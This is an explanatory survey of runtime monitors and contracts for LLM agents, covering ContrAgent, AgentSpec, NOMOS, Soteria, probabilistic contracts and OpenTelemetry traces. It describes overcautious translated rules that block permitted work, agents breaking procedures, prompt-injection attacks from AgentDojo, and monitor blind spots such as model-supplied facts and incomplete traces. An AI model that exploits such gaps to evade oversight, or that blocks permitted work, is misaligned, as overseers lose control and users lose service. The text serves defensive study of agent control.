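*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a monitor for rules of this kind. It treats an agent's run as a sequence of actions and checks it against contracts, without using a language model while the agent runs. ContrAgent started from an open-source monitor by Sponsio Labs, where Xiao and Liu work.

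### Variables, assumptions and guarantees

A contract in ContrAgent is a triple *C* = (*V*, *A*, *G*):

- *V* is a set of true-or-false facts that ordinary code can compute, such as "the agent is calling the refund tool", "the amount is at most €42" or "the agent has made no more than two transfers".
- *A*, the assumption, describes what the agent's surroundings must provide, including tool results, user input and permissions.
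- *G*, the guarantee, describes what the agent must do as long as the assumption holds.

For the shop, the assumption might be that the order database supplies a valid refund limit, and the guarantee might be that the agent never refunds more than that limit. As in Meyer's contracts, this division helps to assign blame. If the database supplies no valid limit, the database is at fault.

Xiao and colleagues write assumptions and guarantees in a temporal logic, which adds the operators "next", "eventually", "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. For example, "refund only after a policy check" becomes "there is no refund until there is a policy check, or there is never a refund". Each formula corresponds to a state machine that reads the run one action at a time. Before any run, ContrAgent checks for contracts that can't all hold together, but a person has to resolve the conflict.

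An unfinished run is harder to judge than a finished one, because a requirement that the agent hasn't met yet may still be met later. ContrAgent therefore gives each contract one of three values during the run:

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| IDLE | The assumption has failed for good, so the guarantee no longer applies |
| FAIL | The agent has broken the guarantee for good, and the assumption has not failed for good |
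| ACTIVE | Neither has happened yet |

Suppose a contract requires a confirmation email after every refund. The contract is ACTIVE between the refund and the email. If the session ends without the email, it becomes FAIL.

When a proposed call would make a contract FAIL, ContrAgent rejects the call before the tool runs and removes it from the recorded sequence. The contract's author chooses whether to block the call, redirect the agent to a safe alternative, or escalate to a person. ContrAgent can also withhold a tool result that breaks an assumption, but this doesn't undo what the tool did.

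### One rule worked by hand

Take the rule "no payment before approval, and approval expires after three steps". A step is one action by the agent, and the approval arrives as the result of a request to the owner. The monitor only has to remember how many more steps the approval will last, so four states are enough:

| Current state | Owner approves | Agent proposes a payment | Any other action |
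|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no valid approval) | Go to 3 | Deny, stay at 0 | Stay at 0 |
| 1 | Go to 3 | Allow, go to 0 | Go to 0 |
| 2 | Go to 3 | Allow, go to 1 | Go to 1 |
| 3 | Go to 3 | Allow, go to 2 | Go to 2 |

The monitor starts in state 0. Here are two runs of the shop's agent, with the state after each step:

| Step | Permitted run | State | Forbidden run | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Owner approves | 3 | Owner approves | 3 |
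| 2 | Look up the order | 2 | Look up the order | 2 |
| 3 | Read the refund procedure | 1 | Read the refund procedure | 1 |
| 4 | Pay: allowed | 0 | Email the customer | 0 |
| 5 | | | Pay: denied | 0 |

The payment call can be identical in both runs. Xiao and colleagues constructed runs for four other rules in which every call was legitimate by itself but the order, history or number of calls broke the rule. ContrAgent caught the violations of all four rules, and a monitor without memory could catch none of them.

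Drawing the machine also shows what the English sentence left open. An agent that pays immediately after the approval ends up in state 2 and can pay again. If the owner meant one payment per approval, every permitted payment should lead to state 0. The rule also doesn't tie the approval to an order or an amount. Because the machine counts steps rather than time, an approval given on Friday is still valid on Monday if the agent has done nothing in between. ContrAgent has a predicate for elapsed time, but its formal model doesn't cover that predicate.

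### ContrAgent in tests

SOPBench is a set of simulated customer-service tasks in seven domains, including a bank, a hotel and a library. Each task comes with a written procedure that either permits or forbids the customer's request. Xiao and colleagues ran 40 tasks per domain with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model:

| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Median extra time per task |
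|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

Prompting did worse as procedures grew longer. With ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks, while the agent under ContrAgent completed all of them. With a weaker model, the prompted agent's safety score fell from 94% to 45%. The agent under ContrAgent kept a safety score of 98% but completed only 68% of permitted tasks.

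These results are strong, but the contracts came from the same procedures that determine the benchmark's right answers, so the results mainly show that contracts can express and enforce those procedures. The contracts did worse on recorded runs, catching about 75% of the unsafe ones across 23 models and only 54.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules missing from the library, which is hard to reconcile with 98% in the live test. False alarms were rare, below 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models.

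They also replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain hostile instructions. Over 22 models, the contracts reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. For GPT-4o, the share fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent completed 71.8% of ordinary tasks. A classifier reduced GPT-4o's share further, to 7.95%, but the agent completed only 41.9% of tasks. A replay can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal. The contracts also relied on the benchmark's own list of legitimate recipients, and a shop would have to supply such a list itself.

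The same contracts can score finished runs, but a count of broken contracts is of little use unless someone has decided which ones matter. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, Claude 3.7 completed 25% to 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain. It never completed a task all four times without breaking a rule. Almost every run broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks completed all four times with no violations rose from zero to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains.

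### What a rule language can express

A state machine over true-or-false facts works well for checking the order of actions but poorly for checking their content. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) connects different kinds of monitors to the same agent. Its example is an agent that repairs computer systems after an incident and sends a report to an outside address.

One of his monitors uses temporal logic. It permits a repair only if there was an approval within the last six steps and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the system) within the last three:

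repair ⇒ (approval within 6 steps) and (checkpoint within 3 steps)

The contract also forbids sending a report that other code has marked as containing a secret. The monitor receives only the action's name and a few true-or-false values, so it can't check the report's destination. A second monitor, written as ordinary code, compares the destination with a list of permitted addresses and searches the text for a secret key. This second monitor receives no record of earlier actions, so it can't check whether anyone approved the repair.

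Ferrando scripted seven runs with six unsafe requests and 28 safe ones. Each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through. Together they stopped all six, and no configuration blocked a safe request. The test shows that the monitors cover different rules, but because it was scripted, it doesn't measure how often a real agent would break those rules.

The meaning of "three steps" depends on the monitor. ContrAgent counts a call and its result as one step, while Ferrando's temporal monitor counts the attempt and the successful completion separately. In the shop's permitted run, two calls came between the approval and the payment. By Ferrando's count, the payment comes five steps after the approval, so a three-step limit would forbid it. If a programmer later stops sending look-ups to the monitor, approvals will last longer even though the rule is the same.

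### Facts that must come from trusted code

A monitor with perfect logic can still reach the wrong verdict if the model controls the facts it checks. Ferrando points out that a model's statement that an action is approved is not evidence of approval. In his system, application code classifies the contents of reports and validates approvals, and an approval counts only if it passes validation. The shop should likewise take approval from the owner's reply, never from the agent's summary of it.

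Trusted code can also make mistakes. In one scripted run, the value that should have marked a report as secret was false, so the temporal monitor allowed the report. The other monitor read the text directly and stopped it.

The facts given to the monitor must also identify the task. In another test, someone had approved a report about incident A, but the agent tried to send one about incident B. The monitor blocked the report when it received the incident numbers and allowed it without them. When Ferrando instead hid the approvals, the monitor blocked both legitimate reports in the test.

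He states the general requirement as a condition on what the monitor observes. Write obs(τ) for the monitor's view of a history τ, and *b*(τ) for the correct answer under the rule. For any two possible histories τ and τ′,

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) ⇒ *b*(τ) = *b*(τ′).

A monitor cannot answer correctly for two histories that look the same to it but require different answers, whatever language its rules use. The empty list of labels in the Agent Control Specification example causes this problem because it is ambiguous.

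### What stopping an agent can't achieve

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which policies a mechanism can enforce by watching a program run. As Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise the result, it can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Any violation occurs at a definite point in the run, so a monitor can prevent it by stopping the program just before that point.

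"No payment without approval" is a safety property, while "every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation" is a liveness property, meaning it requires that something good eventually happens. An unfinished run can't violate the refund rule, because the agent may still send the confirmation, and stopping the agent only ensures that it never does.

ContrAgent works around this by reminding the agent, at the end of the session, of anything it still has to do. If the agent ignores the reminder, ContrAgent can only record the failure. The shop could instead require the confirmation to be the next action. ContrAgent would then reject any other action, but the agent still might not send the confirmation. A ten-minute deadline has the same weakness, since a monitor can detect when the time runs out but can't delay it.

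Schneider's limit applies to monitors that can only halt a run. A monitor that can also perform actions can enforce more. For example, the shop's harness could send a standard confirmation after each refund. The backup controllers and shields for vehicles and water tanks also rely on having an action of their own. But this works only when somebody can write a suitable action in advance, which the shop can do for a confirmation but not for the answer to a customer's question.

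The limit is also a reason to distrust a safety score reported alone, because a monitor that denies every call satisfies every safety property. The second model in the SOPBench test came fairly close to denying every call, scoring 98% on safety and completing 24% of permitted tasks.

### Where the rules come from

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2026) offers a small language for writing rules that a computer can check. A rule has a triggering event, conditions, and an enforcement action. For the shop, the event could be a refund, the condition an amount above €100, and the enforcement action a request for the owner's confirmation. A rule can also make the agent re-examine its own behaviour. Wang and colleagues tried the language on agents that run code, control robots and drive vehicles.

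Most organisations already have their rules in ordinary prose, which a language model could translate. For *AgentSpec*'s robot rules, model-written translations reached a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, so they were usually right when they applied but missed nearly 30% of what they should have covered. Wang and colleagues also report that model-written driving rules kept vehicles from breaking the law in five of eight scenarios.

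Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, looked more closely at what goes wrong. Their system splits a policy document into clauses and has a language model propose rules five times over. Ordinary code then repairs or rejects faulty proposals, and a vote removes proposals that appear too rarely. The code found these faults in two customer-service policies:

| Fault in the proposed rule | Airline (79 proposals) | Retail (53 proposals) |
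|---|---|---|
| It blocks the tool needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| It requires confirmation for a mere look-up | 5 | 0 |
| It checks a field that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool can ever satisfy it | 5 | 0 |
| It applies to every tool and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |

The retail policy, for example, requires the agent to authenticate customers at the start. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that authenticate customers, so no conversation could have continued. In a separate trial without any of the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never have worked. A more capable model produced some of the same faults.

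The checks only compare the rules with the tool definitions, so they can't detect a rule that runs but means the wrong thing. A telecom policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The translated rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time anyone should send one. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying successful runs recorded without the rules. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those runs. The shop could test its own rules by replaying old conversations.

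With the corrected rules in place, the share of the agent's changes that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for retail. Yu and colleagues measured this with a separate set of hand-written rules. The starting figures depend heavily on how one reads the policy. If a customer's single "yes" covers several announced changes, they are 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for retail.

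More than half of the remaining retail violations involved two clauses that the translated rules omitted. The rules also wrongly blocked a few actions. For instance, a rule against modifying basic-economy flights blocked cabin upgrades that the policy allowed.

### After a refusal

As in Xu and colleagues' harness, a refusal affects what the agent does next. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* includes this step in its formal account. The agent follows a plan, and each planned call has a variable *x* waiting for its result. The monitor's answer updates the agent's memory:

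- Allowed: *mem*[*x* ↦ *ok*]
- Denied: *mem*[*x* ↦ *fail*]

Later steps in the plan can read *x* and branch on it. Suppose the shop's plan is to request a refund and, if the request fails, email the customer that the shop has declined it. If the monitor denies the request only until the owner can approve it, the customer would receive a false email.

A call can also affect later calls by changing the monitor's state. In one of the paper's examples, an unwanted call uses up the user's approval, so the monitor denies the reply the user wanted to send. Limiting each approval to one payment, as suggested for the shop, could have the same side effect.

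The paper's security proofs assume that the model departs from the plan on a schedule fixed in advance. The paper leaves to future work the case where the model reads the monitor's responses and chooses its actions based on them. Language-model agents do this, so the proofs don't yet cover how these agents react to a refusal.

Monitors differ in how they treat a refused attempt. If a monitor enters a permanent violation state after an unapproved request, it will refuse every later request, even those the owner has since approved. Ferrando therefore separates attempts from completed effects. The attempt stays in the audit record, but the temporal monitor checks each new request against the current facts.

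When ContrAgent refuses a call, it returns the reason and the step to take first, as in "the action issue_refund was rejected: call check_policy first". These messages don't always help. In the healthcare tasks, the share of permitted tasks completed fell from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't try again after receiving the message, though it was free to. Refusals can also outnumber approvals. In the airline test, *NOMOS* refused 226 attempted changes and admitted 116.

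A refusal is more useful if the agent has another action it can take. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a plan before it calls any tool, and a program verifier checks the plan against the rules. In the paper's example, the verifier rejects a plan to cancel an airline booking because the plan checks that the customer booked within the past 24 hours but not whether the customer has already taken any of the flights. The verifier also looks for points where the plan could get stuck.

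The model may depart from the plan during the run, so a monitor still checks every call. If the monitor refuses a call, the agent receives the reason and the remaining steps of the plan. On 207 tasks with four models, the agents broke none of the specified rules, and their completion rates were 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than with the best rival method. The agents had no violations because the monitor blocks any call that would break the rules used for scoring, so the higher completion rates are better evidence that the plans helped. A language model also drafted the scoring rules, and people then checked them against the policy clause by clause.

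## Contracts that hold with a stated probability

A rule about the order of actions can require the shop's agent to send a confirmation, but it can't make the agent write a good one every time. Some researchers therefore write contracts that allow a stated rate of failure. Such a contract might require a professional tone in at least 95% of sessions.

### Hard rules, soft rules and recovery

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, adapts Meyer's idea of a contract in this way. A contract has six parts, written C = (P, I_hard, I_soft, G_hard, G_soft, R):

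- P contains the preconditions, which must hold when the session starts. The shop's agent might need a working connection to the order database.
- I_hard and I_soft contain invariants, which are conditions on the agent's state at every step. A hard invariant might keep other customers' addresses out of a draft, and a soft one might require a professional tone.
- G_hard and G_soft contain governance constraints, which are conditions on each action. A hard one might cap refunds at the amount paid, and a soft one might limit the time taken to reply.
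- R, the recovery mechanism, supplies a short sequence of corrective actions when the agent breaks a soft constraint, such as telling the model to rewrite the draft. If R has nothing for the situation, the monitor calls for outside help.

Breaking a hard constraint once breaches the contract. The agent may break soft constraints if it recovers in time.

Bhardwaj then scores each step *t* of a session that runs from step 0 to step *T*. C_hard(*t*) is the share of hard constraints that hold at that step, and C_soft(*t*) is the share of soft ones. An agent (*p*, *δ*, *k*)-satisfies the contract if both of these conditions hold for sessions that meet the preconditions:

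- Pr[C_hard(*t*) = 1 for every *t*] ≥ *p*
- Pr[whenever C_soft(*t*) < 1 − *δ*, C_soft(*t′*) ≥ 1 − *δ* for some *t′* from *t* to min(*t* + *k*, *T*)] ≥ *p*

Here *p* is the minimum probability, *δ* is the share of soft constraints the agent may break at any step without having to recover, and *k* is the number of steps it has to recover. Suppose the shop has ten soft constraints and chooses *p* = 0.95, *δ* = 0.1 and *k* = 2. The agent may break one soft constraint at any step. If it breaks two or more at once, it has two more steps to get back to at most one. In at least 95% of sessions, it must recover in time whenever this happens. It must also keep every hard constraint in at least 95% of sessions. The two kinds of failure may occur in different sessions, so as few as 90% of sessions could be free of both.

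The contract tolerates breaches of a "hard" constraint in up to 5% of sessions, so the constraint is weaker than a rule that a reference monitor enforces. With *k* = 1, an agent that alternates between rude and polite messages can satisfy the soft condition, provided the last message is polite. Recovery also can't undo a rude email already sent.

Bhardwaj also calculates what recovery is worth. Let *q* be the probability that the agent complies at one step, and *r* the probability that recovery works after a violation. If the steps are independent, the agent gets through *T* steps without any violation with probability *q*ᵀ. It recovers from every violation with probability at least

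1 − *T*(1 − *q*)(1 − *r*).

With *q* = 0.99, *r* = 0.95 and *T* = 100, the first figure is 37% and the second is 95%. Bhardwaj describes this as turning exponential decay into linear decay, but the linear formula is only a lower bound. Under the same assumptions, the probability of recovering every time is (1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*))ᵀ, which still decays exponentially, but more slowly, and falls to 37% after 2,000 steps instead of 100.

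### What the first experiments measured

Bhardwaj built a library called AgentAssert to check such contracts and tested it in 1,980 sessions, using 200 scenarios and seven models from six vendors. Compliance with hard constraints ranged from 88% to 100%. Recovery always succeeded for the leading models but succeeded 17% of the time for the weakest. The checks took less than 10 milliseconds per action.

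The most striking result was that AgentAssert detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. As Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) acknowledge in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, those agents had nothing that could detect a soft violation. The comparison therefore shows that a monitor finds violations that would otherwise go uncounted, but it doesn't show that the contracts made the agents behave better.

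The first paper also tracks "drift", a score from 0 to 1. The score combines the weighted share of constraints the agent is breaking with how far its recent mix of actions has moved from a reference session. Bhardwaj models drift *D* with an equation in which the agent moves away from its contract at rate *α* and enforcement pulls it back at rate *γ*:

d*D* = (*α* − *γD*) d*t* + *σ* d*W*

The last term adds random variation. In this equation, average drift settles at *α*/*γ*, so *α* = 0.05 and *γ* = 0.25 would give 0.2. Bhardwaj reports that measured drift stayed below 0.27. The mathematics is standard, but it describes an agent only if the agent's drift follows the equation. Bhardwaj and colleagues reuse the equation in the sequel and say that none of the sequel's experiments estimated *α*, *γ* or *σ*.

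### Ten steps at 95%

Suppose each of ten steps in a task complies with its contract 95% of the time. As with the two models that sort and answer the shop's emails, the combined figure depends on how the failures overlap:

| How the failures fall | All ten steps comply |
|---|---|
| Never two in the same run | 50% |
| Independently | 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% |
| Always in the same runs | 95% |

If ten steps each fail in 5% of runs, the whole task fails in 5% of runs when the failures all fall in the same runs, and in 50% when they all fall in different ones. If nothing is known about the overlap, the task's success rate could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. With twenty steps the lower limit is zero, so good test results on every step would not guarantee that the whole task ever succeeds.

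For a chain of agents, Bhardwaj multiplies the probabilities that each agent complies and that each handoff works. Five agents that each comply with probability 0.95, with four handoffs that each work with probability 0.98, give 0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴, or about 71%. Among other conditions, this requires that once the second agent has received an acceptable handoff, its success doesn't depend on what happened inside the first. Bhardwaj recognises that two agents using the same model might violate this condition, but does not test whether they do.

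### Agents that fail together

The sequel tests it. Bhardwaj and colleagues gave two agents 18,000 retail and financial tasks, in which the first agent handed its work to the second. The tasks included order arithmetic and applying a refund policy. Fixed code scored the results, so a model acting as judge could not add shared mistakes of its own. The first agent always used the same small model from Mistral, and the researchers varied the second agent's model, with 6,000 tasks for each choice:

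| Second agent's model | At least one agent failed | Both failed | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 2,418 tasks | 2,177 tasks | 90.0% |
| A different model from the same company | 3,112 tasks | 2,289 tasks | 73.6% |
| A model from another company | 2,501 tasks | 1,987 tasks | 79.4% |

Using a different model reduced the overlap, but using one from a different company did not consistently reduce it further. The middle figure is lowest partly because that model was weaker and often failed alone. A measure that adjusts for failure rates showed no significant difference between the two substitutes. The researchers tried only one model of each kind, so the result is weak evidence for any general advice about vendors.

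In a handoff, the first agent's mistake can also cause the second's. But in smaller tests, agents that worked separately on the same task still tended to fail together, so passed-on mistakes can't explain all of the overlap in failures.

The effect of this overlap depends on what the second agent is for. With the same model in both positions, the agents succeeded on 61% and 63% of tasks. Multiplying these rates underestimates how often a chain works, since it predicts that both agents would succeed on 38% of tasks and both actually succeeded on 60%. When the second agent is a backup, the same method underestimates how often the pair fails. It predicts that both would fail on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. A second copy of the shop's model would therefore protect it from the first copy's mistakes much less than multiplication suggests.

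Bhardwaj and colleagues also developed a way to certify a chain without assuming that its agents succeed or fail independently. They measure how often groups of agents succeed on the same tasks, then calculate the lowest overall success rate consistent with those measurements. In a test with four agents and 717 tasks, all four succeeded 53.3% of the time. Measurements of single agents and pairs gave a lower bound of 24.6% at 95% confidence. Adding groups of three raised it to 41.2%.

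An engineer who fits a standard statistical model of how the failures overlap may get a lower limit that is valid much less often than stated. In a simulation where the model was wrong in a way that data on pairs could not reveal, a limit that should have been valid 95% of the time was valid in 36% of trials with 250 tasks and 1% of trials with 2,000. The result was worse with more tasks because the extra data made the estimate more precise around the wrong value.

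### How many trials a claim needs

The shop can avoid the composition problem by running the whole agent many times and counting the failures. Suppose it wants to support the claim that at least 99% of sessions comply, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were exactly 99%, the chance of *n* sessions in a row without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ. The shop needs this chance to be at most 5%:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

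Showing 99% compliance with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a failure, or 473 if the test plan allows one failure. Showing 99.9% compliance takes 2,995 trials without a failure. Even if the 99% claim is true, a shop with 200 sessions a day could have two that violate the contract every day.

The trials also have to resemble independent samples of the shop's real work. Running one email 299 times gives evidence only about that email. If only 30 of the 299 sessions involve refunds, their clean record supports just 90% compliance for refunds. During a sale, when more customers return things, the overall 99% figure may no longer apply. That figure also applies only to the tested model in the tested harness.

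The calculation assumes the shop fixes the number of trials in advance. An owner who keeps checking the results and stops when they look good will accept bad agents too often. Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a certificate that allows continuous checking. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the success rate is at or below a threshold. Each success increases the winnings and each failure reduces them, and the system issues the certificate when the winnings reach a set level. In simulations where the true rate was exactly at the threshold, it wrongly issued a certificate at most 4.7% of the time, within the permitted 5%.

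The certificate stays in force once issued. In one test, the researchers followed a certified run with 340 consecutive failures, and the software correctly kept the certificate. The certificate supports only the claim that the success rate was above the threshold at some point. The shop would need a separate alarm to learn that its agent had stopped working.

Even the meaning of the three parameters is not settled. *AgentAssay* (2026), which describes a way to test agents, restates Bhardwaj's definition with *k* as the number of consecutive observations instead of the time allowed for recovery. It then claims that test results can "directly certify contract compliance". A high pass rate over *k* observations does not show how quickly an agent recovers from a violation, so two products with the same three published numbers could offer different guarantees.

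### When the verdict is "Indeterminate"

A failure rate also depends on someone being able to recognise a failure. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes a contract that allows for doubt. It has five parts, *b* = (*C*, *I*, *A*, *V*, *G*):

- *C* is the context, including the caller's authority and the evidence the agent must have.
- *I* is the request or event that the contract covers.
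- *A* is the set of acceptable outcomes, which can include declining to answer or passing the case to a person.
- *V* is the procedure that judges a run.
- *G* sets limits on time, cost and tool use, along with absolute prohibitions.

The procedure *V* combines fixed checks with a model-graded rubric, which is a set of written criteria that another model applies. The verdict is "Pass" if a run satisfies both, "Indeterminate" if a grader can't reach a conclusion, and "Fail" otherwise.

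For safety rules and rules about when the agent must decline to answer, Song counts "Indeterminate" as a failure. For quality rules, Song leaves these runs out of the rate and reports them separately. Suppose the shop tests 100 replies for quality and gets 80 passes, 5 failures and 15 indeterminate verdicts. The reported pass rate is 80 out of 85, or 94%, although only 80% of the replies passed. That rate could be misleading if the 15 excluded replies were harder cases. Bhardwaj and colleagues had this problem when 1,365 of 2,000 planned runs with one model produced no usable result, mostly because the model returned empty text. They treated the remaining 635 as weak evidence, since a model that returns nothing might also have failed the task.

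The rubric adds another uncertainty. If a grader recognises only half of the bad replies, it could reject 1% of replies when 2% are bad. So 299 approvals in a row support the claim that the grader would approve at least 99% of replies, but not that 99% are good. Song asks for calibrated rubrics, which in practice means people have to judge a sample of the same replies.

Song also requires the agent to distinguish missing evidence from evidence of absence. If the parcel company's tracking service times out, the shop's agent must identify what is missing and either decline to answer or pass the case on. It must not tell the customer that the parcel doesn't exist. This is one of the easier parts of the contract to check, because ordinary code can record that the lookup failed.

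To decide whether to release a new version, Song repeats each scenario several times and counts it as passed only if every attempt passes. An agent that passes 95% of independent attempts would pass all eight of eight attempts only 66% of the time. Song's contract template requires all scenarios for safety rules and 95% of scenarios for quality rules to pass in this way. Separate targets matter because an average can hide a serious loss. In Song's example, a new version raises accuracy from 86% to 91% but adds a 4% failure rate on a compliance rule.

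Song illustrates the method with two case studies but states that neither is a controlled experiment on a named model. Therefore, no one has yet measured whether teams that write these contracts end up with more reliable agents.

### Monitors that learn from past runs

Bhardwaj and Song both start with rules that people write. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) instead uses records of earlier runs to estimate whether an agent is heading for an unsafe state, so that a monitor can step in before the agent gets there.

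To use ProbGuard, experts choose a list of true-or-false facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of facts is a state, and the experts define which states are unsafe. ProbGuard counts how often agents moved from one state to another and converts the counts to probabilities. In one household example, agents in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on in 31 of 184 recorded transitions, or 17%. ProbGuard also gives a small probability to possible transitions that never appeared in the records. During a run, it calculates the probability of staying safe from the current state and intervenes when the result falls below a chosen threshold.

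In driving simulations, ProbGuard gave up to 15.84 seconds' warning of a violation at a threshold that caused no false alarms. With household agents, prompting the model to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the original task completion. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but lowered task completion more than prompting did.

Under standard assumptions, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues can bound the error from having too few records. In this kind of model, the next state is assumed to depend only on the current one, so if the list of facts omits how long the agent has been out of the kitchen, the monitor gives the same forecast after one minute as after nine. The probabilities also describe the agent that produced the records, so the shop would have to collect new records after changing the agent's model.

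Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, learn when to stop a run that is likely to fail. Their monitor combines simple facts, such as "this tool call failed" and "the agent has repeated an earlier action". A rule fires when all its facts are true, and the monitor fires when any of its rules does. Because one failed call proves little, the monitor accumulates evidence over the run. At each step *s*, *X*ₛ is 1 if the monitor fires and 0 if it doesn't, and the monitor multiplies its evidence by

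exp(*λX*ₛ) / (1 − *p*₀ + *p*₀ exp(*λ*)).

Here *p*₀ is a reference rate of firing for runs that don't need help, and *λ* sets how much each firing counts. With *p*₀ = 0.2 and exp(*λ*) = 3, each firing multiplies the evidence by about 2.14 and each quiet step by 0.71. If the threshold is 20, four firings in a row are enough to reach it, but with one quiet step in between, it takes five.

In a test on a small coding agent, the monitor saved 34.46% of the tokens and raised the share of correct results among finished runs from 18.33% to 21.59%. It interrupted 13.64% of the runs that needed no intervention.

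These percentages would fit a test of 120 runs in which the monitor stopped 29 runs that would have failed and three of the 22 that would have succeeded. If so, the false-positive rate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 35%. Even the reported rate would be too high for a monitor that cancels refunds, though it might be acceptable for one that asks a person to look at a struggling agent.

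### Past samples and future sessions

All these methods are open to the objection that a measured failure rate describes past runs and guarantees nothing about the next one. Stating the rate in a contract doesn't add that guarantee. In Bhardwaj's format, *p* is an entry in a settings file, and anyone can write 0.99 there. The theorems are used to calculate further probabilities from figures such as *p*, *q* and *r*, but somebody has to measure those figures first. Bhardwaj therefore claims too much in describing the probabilistic guarantees as derived from the structure of the contract itself.

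In the more careful sequel, Bhardwaj and colleagues define a certificate as a lower limit on reliability, together with its assumptions and scope. The scope is the tested mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents. They say that a model upgrade invalidates the certificate and that their work doesn't establish how quickly a certificate becomes unreliable as conditions change. Chen and colleagues similarly assume that future runs don't differ systematically from the recorded ones. In Song's more practical approach, every external change triggers a new round of tests, and the team also checks live runs against the contract.

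Much of the objection still holds after these replies, but samples can provide evidence about the future. If tomorrow's emails come from the same population as the tested ones, 299 successes are good evidence about tomorrow. However, the shop can't confirm in advance that they will, and a dishonest customer doesn't choose an email at random. The rate is most useful for ordinary mistakes in work that changes slowly, and least useful for rare or deliberate attacks.

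Bhardwaj and colleagues also separate enforcement from certification. A monitor that denies every excessive refund doesn't need an estimate of how often the model requests one. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies this idea to whole contracts. It proves that, under four assumptions, a contract holds from its start until it closes for any sequence of tool calls the agent requests. As with the Simplex architecture, the result doesn't depend on how often the model behaves well, but the assumptions about the tools and their surroundings must be true. The shop could use such a proof for its daily refund limit. The shop has no formula for whether a reply answers the customer's question, so it would still have to test a sample of replies.

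## What a monitor can read: activity records and written reasoning

The shop needs a record of each session to test a sample of its agent's replies. The harness can write this record, called a trace, while the agent works. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read that text. Blocking an action still requires a hook, but the trace and the written reasoning provide much of the information a monitor uses.

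### The trace of one email

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for recording what software does. An OpenTelemetry trace consists of spans. Each span records one operation, with a name, start and end times, and labelled values called attributes, and can contain other spans. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to models, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents and tools.

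Suppose the shop's agent answers the customer who asked about her parcel. With invented figures, the trace might look like this:

| Span | Time | Recorded by default | Recorded only on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent shop-mail` | 9.6 s | Agent's name | Standing instructions |
| → `chat model-a` | 2.8 s | Model, 1,900 tokens in, 40 out | Customer's email, request to search |
| → `execute_tool search_orders` | 0.3 s | Tool's name, call ID | Order number, order record |
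| → `chat model-a` | 3.9 s | Model, 2,200 tokens in, 160 out | Conversation so far, request to send |
| → `execute_tool send_email` | 0.5 s | Tool's name, call ID | Recipient, text, confirmation |
| → `chat model-a` | 2.1 s | Model, 2,400 tokens in, 30 out | Conversation so far, closing note |

The conventions make the text optional because it can be very long and may contain personal data. Without it, the shop can still check that the agent looked up the order before it sent an email, which is enough for some rules about the sequence of actions. It can't check who received the email or whether its contents were true.

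*AI agent observability*, a guide by the software company Sentry, gives an example of what ordinary server logs miss. The log records a successful request that took 4.2 seconds. During that time, the agent called its model five times, chose the wrong tool on the third call, received outdated information, and summarised it accurately. The default attributes would identify the tool, but only the recorded result would show that the information was outdated.

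The harness writes the trace, so the trace can omit an action without any sign that something is missing. The host-supplied snapshot in the Agent Control Specification has the same limitation.

### A vocabulary that keeps changing

According to Greptime (2026), a database company, the conventions for models, agents and MCP still had the status "Development" in May 2026. Version 1.37 replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` and reorganised how a trace stores the conversation. Earlier versions created a separate event for every message, so long conversations produced too many events to search easily. Version 1.41 required each tool span's name to include the tool's name and split the agent span into two kinds, one for calls to a remote agent and one for an agent running in the same program.

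OpenTelemetry tries to protect existing users from these changes. A library that follows version 1.36 or earlier should keep its old names by default and switch to the latest ones only if the user sets an environment variable. This keeps old dashboards working, but two well-maintained harnesses can then use different names for the same attribute. A monitor that searches for only one name will miss records that use the other.

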